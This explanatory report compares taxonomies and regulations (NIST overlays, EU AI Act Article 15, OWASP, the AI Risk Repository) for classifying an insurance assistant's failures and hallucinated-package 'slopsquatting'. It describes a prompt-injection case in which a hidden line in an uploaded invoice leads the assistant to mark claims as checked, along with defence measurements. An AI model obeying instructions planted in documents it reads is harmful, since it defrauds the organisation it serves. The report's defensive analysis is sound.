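NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls with extra guidance for a particular kind of system. NIST offers them as an optional starting point. The project began in 2025 as "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". In October 2026 it became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new abbreviation clashes with SP 800-53, where SI already stands for the "System and Information Integrity" family, which includes SI-10, the control for validating input.

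The project covers five uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The furthest along is the predictive one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline from January, explains how the agency builds an overlay:

1. It matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy with controls in SP 800-53.
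2. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming that it follows NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
3. It adapts the controls to the particular use.

The entry for AC-6, least privilege, shows what the third step adds. The standard set already includes this control, so the overlay only explains how to apply it to AI. NIST extends it beyond people to services, models and AI agents, and suggests giving each automated process its own identity with access only to the data it needs. The entry ends with the identifiers of two poisoning attacks.

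The method starts from a taxonomy of attacks, so it cannot start from an accidental failure. Drift appears only in passing, under CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse the impact of changes. NIST warns under this control that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift or make outputs less accurate. Each entry has a field for a related attack, so this warning carries the identifier for evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to get a wrong result. Failure C involved no attacker and no configuration change.

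Some controls have blanks that an organisation could fill in to cover failure C. RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, lets each organisation set its own schedule, and NIST recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at regular intervals. The insurer could run its test questions on the same schedule, and also after any change to the policy terms.

The overlays are well behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it postponed the first drafts to between April and June and planned to finish the series in 2027. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page still listed only the 2025 concept paper and the January outline. The insurer would need the volumes on generative AI and on agents, and neither has an outline yet.

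### Where the three example failures fall

| Failure | Maloyan | Burke and colleagues | NIST's overlay method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | No row | Model failure, as a hallucination | No attack to start from |
| B: hidden instruction | Prompt injection: SI-10, AC-6, AC-3 | Model manipulation | Prompt injection, in volumes that NIST has yet to draft |
| C: outdated excess | No row | Model failure, as an operational error | No attack to start from |

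All three schemes can accommodate failure B, because security staff designed them and B is a security failure. An organisation that starts from its controls can also accommodate failures A and C. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, starts from controls in a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of AI in customer service, among other activities. OCC (2026) gives data governance, performance monitoring and testing their own headings, separate from cybersecurity, and pairs each part of the framework with an example of an AI risk. The framework doesn't apply to insurers, but the approach would suit one. Listing performance monitoring first would lead the insurer to ask how the assistant could perform badly, and failures A and C are two of the ways.

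### How crosswalks age

A crosswalk goes out of date when either of the lists it connects changes. Maloyan's OWASP table uses the 2023 edition, in which LLM04 is denial of service, but number 4 in the 2026 edition is the supply chain. A reader who looked up the 2026 number in Maloyan's table would find controls for keeping a service running under heavy traffic, and none for checking where a model came from. The mistake resembles failure C, because the row was correct until OWASP renumbered its list.

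Larger crosswalks need more upkeep. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from September 2026, maps 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, which makes 1,275 pairs of a risk and a framework. If each framework changed once every three years, maintainers would have to recheck more than 400 pairs a year, not counting changes to the four lists.

NIST's overlays could have the same problem before they are finished. The January outline cites attack identifiers from the 2025 taxonomy, and NIST released a draft successor to that taxonomy in November. If the final overlays still cite the 2025 edition, their users will have to check whether each identifier still has the same meaning.

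A row can mislead readers even when both sides are current, because the listed control may address only part of the threat. Some crosswalks therefore label how the threat and control are related. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026), which covers web applications, follows a NIST method that uses terms from set theory. It records that the risk "Broken Access Control" intersects with a control on continuous monitoring, meaning that they overlap but neither contains the other. Monitoring therefore addresses only part of the risk.

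The insurer can limit these problems by recording in every row the editions of both frameworks, the date of the last check, and the kind of match. It could then find every row that cites a replaced edition.

### Compliance and fewer failures

Following a crosswalk more readily produces evidence that an organisation has complied than evidence that its controls work. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* describes CSA's recommended sequence: identify the AI systems to protect, select controls, put them in place, and use a 320-question questionnaire to check compliance. An organisation can publish its own answers in a CSA registry or, for a higher level of certification, have an outside auditor examine its controls.

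An audit makes the answers more trustworthy, but a truthful "yes" to a question about filters shows only that a filter exists. Neither Catteddu nor Bregkou reports whether organisations that adopt the matrix have fewer failures. Such a comparison would be difficult because organisations with good security staff are probably more likely to adopt the matrix and would have fewer failures even without it.

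An insurer can test its own controls more directly by running the same attacks with each control off and on. Suppose testers submit 200 doctored invoices each time:

| Configuration | Invoices that get a claim marked as checked |
|---|---|
| No control | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Filter for suspicious text | 54 of 200 (27%) |
| No permission to mark claims | 0 of 200 |

Both controls would get a "yes" on a questionnaire. The filter's three-point improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but removing the permission stops this attack completely.

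Maloyan provides measurements of this kind for several defences developed in the thesis:

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven different models vote, replacing one small model that grades answers | 73.8% | 19.3% |
| Several layers of defence | 90% | 15–25% |
| Restrictions and checks on an agent's use of tools | 53.7% | 12.4% |

These large reductions are only indirect evidence for the controls in Maloyan's crosswalk. The voting system has no counterpart in the prompt injection row. The third defence is closer to that row's controls because it limits each session to a fixed list of permitted tool calls, much as AC-6 and AC-3 would. However, Maloyan combined that limit with several other mechanisms, including signed tool calls and an isolated environment for running code, so the overall result, from a benchmark of 847 scenarios, does not show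 how much least privilege contributed. Nasr and colleagues' experiments also suggest that attackers would succeed more often if they studied a defence before trying to break it.

All of these measurements concern attacks. For failure A, the insurer could compare the share of false replies with and without a check against the policy text. For failure C, it could measure how many days pass between a change in the terms and the last outdated answer. A control that cuts this delay from 60 days to one has an obvious benefit that attack success rates don't measure.

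NIST is working on the two columns that crosswalks tend to leave empty, evidence and ownership. For evidence, it has drafted a revised method for identifying which SP 800-53 controls an organisation can test as part of continuous monitoring. For ownership, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report counts harm from malfunctions as an incident alongside attacks, so an incident record kept on that basis could include all three of the insurer's failures. But NIST lists both collecting evidence and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

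## How the EU AI Act separates accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act divides the reliability of high-risk systems into accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies can choose whether to use a crosswalk or a NIST profile, but authorities can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

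### Three headings and their measures

Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of all three and perform consistently throughout its life cycle. The measures differ by heading:

| Heading | Requirement | Measures in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level | The provider declares the level and the metrics in the instructions for use |
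| Robustness | To be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Technical and organisational measures; optionally redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans; control of feedback loops |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance | Where appropriate, measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, breaches of confidentiality, and flaws in the model |

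*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article. Six concern AI-specific risks, one concerns process, and one concerns documentation.

Redundancy means having a backup. If the insurance assistant's document search fails, a second copy of the search index could take over, or the software could send every question to a clerk. A second copy of the language model would help less, because both copies might generate the same false refund rule.

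In a feedback loop, a system learns from its own output. If the insurer fine-tunes the model each month on the previous month's replies, and the 60-day refund rule gets into those replies, the model trains on the rule and may state it more often. The article limits this requirement to systems that continue to learn after release and to "possibly biased outputs". An assistant that saves notes and reads them later can create a similar loop without further training, and it is unclear whether that counts as learning.

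The Act's cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection. Prompt injection through a hidden instruction still fits the paragraph's description of inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. The list is also a minimum, so a provider cannot ignore an attack just because the list omits it.

### Which systems and insurance purposes count

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to language models on their own. A model comes under it when someone builds it into such a system, which can happen in two ways.

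One way an AI system can be high-risk is by being a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Amendments adopted in 2026 exclude components that only assist users or make a service more convenient, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A chatbot that explains a medical device's menus would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that tells a nurse what dose to set would probably be covered.

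The other route to high-risk status is the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health policies. It does not cover home or motor insurance, or claims handling. The assistant described so far, which answers questions about home policies and processes repair invoices, is therefore not high-risk under this entry.

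To classify the three failures, suppose the insurer also sells health insurance and extends the assistant to assess applicants and calculate their premiums. Because the insurer built the assistant, it is the provider and must meet Article 15. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles individuals, as this one would. The insurer might keep its other customer service outside the rules by running pricing as a separate system.

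### Duties of the model's supplier

The company that rents the model to the insurer has different duties. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and tell the companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test them against attacks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

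Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that these additional duties include cybersecurity but not robustness. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the security duties for the model are about preventing theft or copying, while those for the finished system are about how it behaves when somebody interferes with it. A supplier could meet its own duties even though its model sometimes invents refund rules, and the insurer would have to deal with them.

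The amended Act requires the insurer and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the insurer needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

A supplier can also become responsible for a high-risk system. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidance covers multi-purpose systems, including language models accessed through an API. Under the draft, providers of these systems stay outside the high-risk rules only if their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses.

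### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council agreed to an amending regulation the following summer. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, sets two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Start of the duties |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
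| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. The lawmakers attributed the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If the insurer launches its pricing assistant in November 2027, Article 15 will apply only once the insurer significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model would probably count as such a change, whereas new policy wording in the document store probably would not. This gives the insurer a reason to keep an old model longer than it otherwise would. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

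### Where the three example failures fall

The failures look much the same in health insurance, except that the invoice in failure B comes from a clinic instead of a repair shop.

| Failure | Heading | Measure that fits the text |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Accuracy, and arguably robustness | A declared level of accuracy; a fail-safe for questions that the documents do not answer |
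| B: hidden instruction | Cybersecurity | Protection against inputs designed to cause a mistake |
| C: outdated excess | Robustness, with an effect on accuracy | A procedure for replacing documents when the terms change |

Failure B fits the cybersecurity heading easily if the clinic planted the line. If the customer planted it, she may not look like an "unauthorised third party", because she was an authorised user of the assistant. The better reading is that she was authorised to upload an invoice but not to approve her own claim. *Regulating AI Agents* also includes users among the people whose interference a system must resist. On this reading, the insurer can classify the failure without finding out who wrote the line, whereas under NIST's attack taxonomy it has to find out first.

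Intention still matters, though. Russinovich and colleagues describe the accidental disclosure of a discount list, which would belong under robustness because nobody tried to exploit anything.

Failure C is an inconsistency between the system and its surroundings, because the stored terms no longer match the real ones. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "natural robustness" for resistance to changes like this one, which arise without an attacker.

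It also makes the declared accuracy wrong. If 5% of questions concern the excess and the assistant answered all of them correctly in December, its overall accuracy falls by five percentage points on 1 January. The Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### Is an invented rule an accuracy or a robustness failure?

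Failure A is harder to classify. Tamponi and colleagues do not discuss hallucination, but they explain that robustness tests use a system's normal performance as their baseline. Nothing had disturbed the assistant when it invented the rule, so the error is part of that baseline, which suggests an accuracy failure.

The legal text can also be read the opposite way. The robustness paragraph covers errors "within the system", so it does not require an outside disturbance. Recital 75, in the Act's introductory text, also mentions unexpected situations. A question about the seventh week could be such a situation if the documents do not answer it.

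Under the stronger reading, an ordinary invented rule is an accuracy failure. If every wrong answer counted as an error within the system, the Act would hardly need to list accuracy separately. Being resilient to an error also more naturally means continuing to work despite it than never making one. The same false reply would be a robustness failure if the correct rule was in the document store and a search fault hid it.

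Whether an error counts as a failure of accuracy or of robustness affects the standard the insurer has to meet. Accuracy has to be "appropriate", which allows some errors if preventing them would cost too much or make the assistant refuse too many questions. Robustness has to be as high "as possible", which sounds stricter. An insurer accused of tolerating invented rules would therefore prefer to have them treated as accuracy errors.

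The choice of heading has a limited effect on documentation. Article 15 requires a declared metric only for accuracy, but *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a separate duty, based on Article 13 and Annex IV, to give information about robustness and cybersecurity and their limitations. The insurer therefore can't leave failure A out, whichever heading it chooses. The instructions for use are for the organisation that deploys the system, which here is the insurer itself, so a customer may never see the declared figures.

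The difference matters most in testing. For example, the insurer could test the assistant on 500 questions that its documents answer, then hide the relevant passages and ask the same questions again. In the second round, the assistant should reply that it has no information.

| Test | Acceptable replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages available | 485 of 500 | 97% |
| Relevant passages hidden | 350 of 500 | 70% |

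An insurer that tested only accuracy, using questions taken from its own documents, could declare 97% accuracy and never discover that the assistant invents an answer in 30% of cases where it finds nothing relevant. Adding unanswerable questions to the accuracy test would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to think of including them. The robustness test makes finding the problem less dependent on luck because it requires the insurer to consider what could be missing. The insurer would do best to run both tests and report failure A under accuracy.

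### Criticism of the terms

Nolte and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving important terms undefined and using them inconsistently. They read robustness as resistance to unintentional causes and cybersecurity as resistance to intentional ones. Article 15 does not state this division explicitly, and it uses "resilient" for both. They also note a mismatch between the Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level and its requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible".

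Part of that mismatch arose during the legislative process. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes a draft under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The final wording requires resilience only as far as "possible". This is realistic, because no system withstands every error, but the wording does not explain what limits the "possible". The limits might include cost and the loss of accuracy that some safeguards cause. The paper also objected that the draft used "resilience" more narrowly than engineers do, although it found that the article as a whole covered the usual meaning.

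Specialists still draw the boundary between robustness and cybersecurity in different places. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attacks, which Nolte and colleagues would call cybersecurity. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because a footnote limits the passage to adversarial robustness and the paper covers the rest elsewhere. Even so, a lawyer who reads an engineer's report of "robustness testing" may think the tests covered typing errors and broken searches when they covered attacks.

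Labelling a failure as a cybersecurity problem or a robustness problem can also have legal consequences. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. No similar rule applies to accuracy or robustness. A manufacturer could rely on this rule for prompt injection, but would still have to show separately that its product copes with outdated documents.

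### Leaving the detail to standards

Tamponi and colleagues also complain that Article 15 sets general aims without metrics or thresholds, but their examples show why a law covering every kind of AI could hardly include them. They compare two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other, for tuberculosis, was trained on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested on American ones. Both studies compared the same performance measure before and after the attack or change in data, but neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find.

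The Act therefore leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the requirements they cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after a standards body has published the standard and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

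Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, planned for August 2025, would be delayed until 2026. According to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the standard on quality management had been published by July 2026, while those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts. Public consultation on the cybersecurity draft has since closed, on 15 July according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft's scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, closely follows the attacks named in Article 15 and includes both organisational and technical safeguards.

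Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, records that the plan in May 2025 was to cover both in one document. DIN now lists a separate project for each, and both began on 4 August 2026. That left less than 16 months before the duties apply to health insurance pricing. The split matches the Act's headings, but whoever writes the two standards will have to decide which should cover invented answers, or risk leaving them out of both.

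Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to these European standards, so people affected by a system may be unable to read the rules it follows. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, is concerned about how transparent and inclusive the standard-setting process is. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after the group complained about the Commission's role in that process.

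Tamponi and colleagues would keep general standards for shared terms and principles but add specific ones for each field, supported by a regularly updated collection of tests and good practices. An insurance standard, for example, could require a provider to test its assistant whenever policy terms change and to set a maximum delay before the old terms disappear from its answers. The insurer could then show an auditor how it handles failure C without first settling what "as resilient as possible" means.

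## The same failures placed in every taxonomy

Ten schemes, from the 2019 list to the EU AI Act, classify the insurance assistant's three failures as follows:

| Scheme | A: invented refund rule | B: hidden instruction | C: outdated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues' 2019 list | None | Intentional failure, closest to a perturbation attack | Distribution shift |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | None | Direct or indirect prompt injection, depending on who wrote the line | None |
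| Kumar and Mishra | Consistency and reliability of outputs | Adversarial attacks | OOD generalisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | OOD robustness | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness |
| Vinay | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Conflict with business rules |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Misinformation | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Confabulation | Information security | Confabulation or information integrity |
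| Maloyan's crosswalk | None | Prompt injection | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy | Model failure | Model manipulation | Model failure |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | Cybersecurity | Robustness |

Every scheme covers failure B. NIST's attack taxonomy and Maloyan's crosswalk omit failures A and C because both schemes are organized mainly around attackers. The 2019 list covers accidents in six of its 17 entries, but it lacks A because it predates chatbots built on language models.

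Schemes that sort by harm or outcome, such as OWASP's list, can classify every wrong answer but tend to put A and C in the same class. Vinay's scheme sorts by location and separates them. The customer sees a wrong figure in a reply in both cases, but one failure arises in the model and the other in how the insurer maintains its documents.

The schemes also differ in how soon the insurer can apply them. A customer's complaint is enough to label a reply as misinformation. An engineer has to trace the failure before assigning it a location, and the insurer may need a fraud investigation to choose between NIST's two kinds of prompt injection. An incident register could therefore record the harm first and add the location and the attacker later.

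### An invented package and a real attacker

Each of the three failures is an accident, an attack, or both. Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages, bundles of code published by others, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command downloads a package by name, and installing it can run code on the programmer's computer. Coding assistants also write these commands, and they sometimes name a package that doesn't exist.

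Suppose one of the insurer's programmers asks a coding assistant for a program that sorts scanned invoices. The program it writes needs a package with a plausible name that nobody has published. The programmer runs the install command, gets an error message and loses ten minutes. Two months later, an attacker who has noticed that assistants suggest this name publishes a malicious package under it. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion runs the same command, which now succeeds, and the attacker's code runs inside the insurance company.

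Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, calls this attack slopsquatting. The attacker needs no access to the model or the insurer, because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. The assistant can give the same answer before and after the attack, because the attack changes only the registry.

### The 2024 measurements

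*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of package names invented by language models. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

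The packages a program needs cannot always be identified from its code, because the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. The researchers therefore collected the install commands in the samples and asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registries' lists from 10 January 2024.

The models made up 440,445 (19.7%) of the 2.23 million package names they produced. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

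An attacker can exploit an invented name only if it comes up again. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Only one model produced each of 81% of the distinct invented names.

Few of the invented package names were misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package name, and almost half were at least six edits away, so a filter for misspelled versions of popular packages would miss most of them. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which suggests that the models sometimes confused the two languages.

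Distribution shift also contributed. Every model invented Python packages more often when the task concerned a recent topic, at a rate about 10% higher on average. An assistant's rate could therefore rise as its training data ages, even if nobody changes the model.

### Fewer inventions, sometimes at a cost

Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to reduce invented package names on two open models. With retrieval, each prompt included five statements about real packages that might suit the task. In self-refinement, the model judged whether each package it had named was valid and, if not, tried again up to five times. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on earlier answers with the invented names removed.

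| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B: invented names | CodeLlama 7B: invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call almost any package valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it also lowered the share of a standard set of programming problems that the models solved, from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek Coder and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama. The paper's abstract describes the methods as maintaining code quality, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek Coder's result. An insurer that looked only at the rate of invented packages would choose fine-tuning and could end up with a model that solves far fewer programming problems.

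### Rates in 2026

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, so its rates are now history. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same tasks to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers:

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
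| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the tasks. The share of answers is closer to how often a programmer would see an invented name. The share of mentions is better for comparing how reliable the suggestions are that the models do make.

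DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. But the best rate in 2026 is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024. The comparison is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list packages. Churilov also did not test agents that can search a registry while they work, and these might do much better.

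Smaller models still hallucinate packages at high rates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* notes that earlier studies found that the rate depends on model size and programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python without any defence, across eight models, some very small. Retrieval lowered the rate to 11.5%, but DoLa, which changes how a model chooses its tokens, raised it to 32.3%.

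Even invented package names, an apparently simple class, are easy to miscount. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and found that many were correct import names of real packages, while others belonged to packages that already existed when the model suggested them. Correcting these errors lowered the rates by about a fifth. Similarly, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports that counting Python's standard library modules as invented would have raised its average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

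All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. Attackers do not seem to have exploited this much so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware for one. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

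Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake during those six months, so the study could test whether publishing names attracts attackers. Somebody registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. With so few registrations, the study could have detected only a large effect.

### No single class covers the package case

*PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes monitoring a model as it writes so that it names only real packages, describes package hallucination both as a factual hallucination and as an opening for attacks on the software supply chain. Most taxonomies put these two halves in different classes or have no class for one of them:

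| Scheme | The invented name | The malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's attack taxonomy | None | Probably none, because the target is the programmer's computer |
| Vinay | Hallucination or tool-invocation error | None |
| OWASP's 2026 list | Misinformation | Supply chain |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Confabulation | Value chain and component integration; information security |
| Maloyan's crosswalk | None | Supply chain |
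| Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy | Model failure | Insecure supply chain |

In Vinay's scheme, an invented package resembles a call to a nonexistent function, an error Vinay expects to show up when the program runs. But once an attacker has registered the package's name, the installation succeeds and no error appears.

OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation includes the whole attack as its first example scenario. One safeguard it lists is cross-checking answers with trusted external sources. A programmer who follows this advice will look up the package on the registry. Before the attack, the search returns nothing and the programmer is safe, but afterward it returns the malicious package, which the programmer may take as confirmation that the assistant was right. The entry also recommends secure coding practices, which could include checking the package's origin, but it does not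 describe such a check.

Spracklen and colleagues make the same objection to filters that compare a model's output with a list of existing packages. If the model invents 4% of the 10,000 package names it suggests to the insurer's programmers each year, they receive 400 invented names. If somebody has registered 1% of those, an existence check stops 396 but lets through the four registered names, which are the only ones that could contain malware.

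OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* combines controls from both classes. It tells programmers to verify that a package exists, and also to look at its age, its downloads and the history of whoever maintains it. It recommends blocking packages below a minimum age and keeping a list of approved packages. For the insurer, these controls would work as follows:

| Control | Nobody has registered the name | Attacker registered it last week | Attacker registered it three months ago |
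|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the package exists | Stops the installation | No protection | No protection |
| Block packages less than 30 days old | Nothing to install | Stops the installation | No protection |
| Allow only approved packages | Stops the installation | Stops the installation | Stops the installation |

An approved list doesn't replace the other controls. It depends on the person who approves new packages, and a hurried reviewer might add one because the assistant recommended it and it exists. Spracklen and colleagues also call such lists blunt, since somebody has to keep them up to date. Nor does a list correct the original mistake, so the programmer still has to rewrite a program that needs a package the assistant invented. The insurer therefore needs one control that makes the assistant's suggestions more accurate and another that limits what its programmers can install.

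### Cause, intent and timing across 74 frameworks

The package case is hard to classify partly because an AI system made the mistake and a person exploited it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, asked who or what causes a risk, whether anyone intends it and when it arises, and applied these questions to other people's lists of AI risks. The current version of their database, described in a March 2026 edition of the paper, contains 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, could code 1,480 of these by cause:

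| Question | Share of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI system 42%; people 38%; other 21% |
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes 35%; no 35%; other about 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; other 25% |

"Other" includes entries that do not answer the question, as well as risks that arise from people and AI systems together or span both periods. Between 30% and 76% of the coded entries therefore lack a definite answer to at least one of the three questions, depending on how many are coded "Other" on more than one.

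These shares describe what authors write about, not how often failures happen, and several entries can describe the same risk in different words. The table therefore does not show that 35% of an insurer's incidents will be deliberate.

The repository has a second taxonomy, of seven domains and 24 subdomains, which sorts risks by hazard and harm. The two taxonomies would classify the examples like this:

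| Event | Cause | Intended? | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | AI system | No | False or misleading information |
| B: hidden instruction | Person | Yes | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| C: outdated excess | Person, because nobody replaced the wording | No | False or misleading information; lack of robustness |
| Invented package name | AI system | No | False or misleading information |
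| Malicious package | Person | Yes | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |

Cause and intent together separate A, B and C, which many longer lists fail to do. Timing does not separate any of the five events, because they all happen after deployment. The classification of C is debatable, since one could also blame the assistant for giving the wrong figure.

The two halves of the package case get the same codes as failures A and B, but these failures don't all need the same controls. Removing the assistant's permission to mark claims prevents failure B but has no effect on a malicious package. These questions help find gaps in a list of risks, but they are too general for choosing a safeguard.

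If the insurer coded the package case as one event, the cause would be "other", because a person and an AI system both caused it. Neither answer about intent would fit, because the mistake was accidental and the attack was deliberate. Coding the mistake and the attack as separate events solves this, but then somebody has to record that they are linked.

### One label or several

Slattery and colleagues allow only one answer to each question about cause, but they let a risk belong to several domains. People who design incident registers also have to choose between one label per incident and several. A single label makes totals easy to read, because 50 incidents produce 50 labels, and makes it clear which team should respond.

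In the package case, however, using a single label loses a control. If the insurer files the event under misinformation, it goes to the team that chose the coding assistant. That team may add retrieval or switch to a better model, but programmers can still install a week-old package from an unknown publisher. If the insurer files it under supply chain, the security team may block new packages, but nobody measures how often the assistant invents package names. A fixed order of precedence would make the labels consistent but would not restore the missing control. It can also determine which class looks most common, as Beesetty's experiment showed.

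With several labels, both teams see the event, but the insurer may count its risk twice. The expected yearly loss from malicious packages is

names suggested × share invented × share of those with malware × share installed × loss per installation

Suppose the assistant suggests 10,000 names a year, 4% are invented, 0.1% of the invented names lead to malware, programmers install half of those, and each installation costs €50,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.001 × 0.5 × €50,000 = €10,000. A register that lists this loss under both misinformation and supply chain appears to show a risk of €20,000. Dividing the loss equally would correct the total, but each team would then see only €5,000, although either might be able to prevent more than that.

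The benefits of controls are just as easy to count twice:

| Controls | Change | Remaining loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | €10,000 | |
| Retrieval | Inventions fall from 4% to 2% | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Limits on new packages | Installations fall from 50% to 10% | €2,000 | €8,000 |
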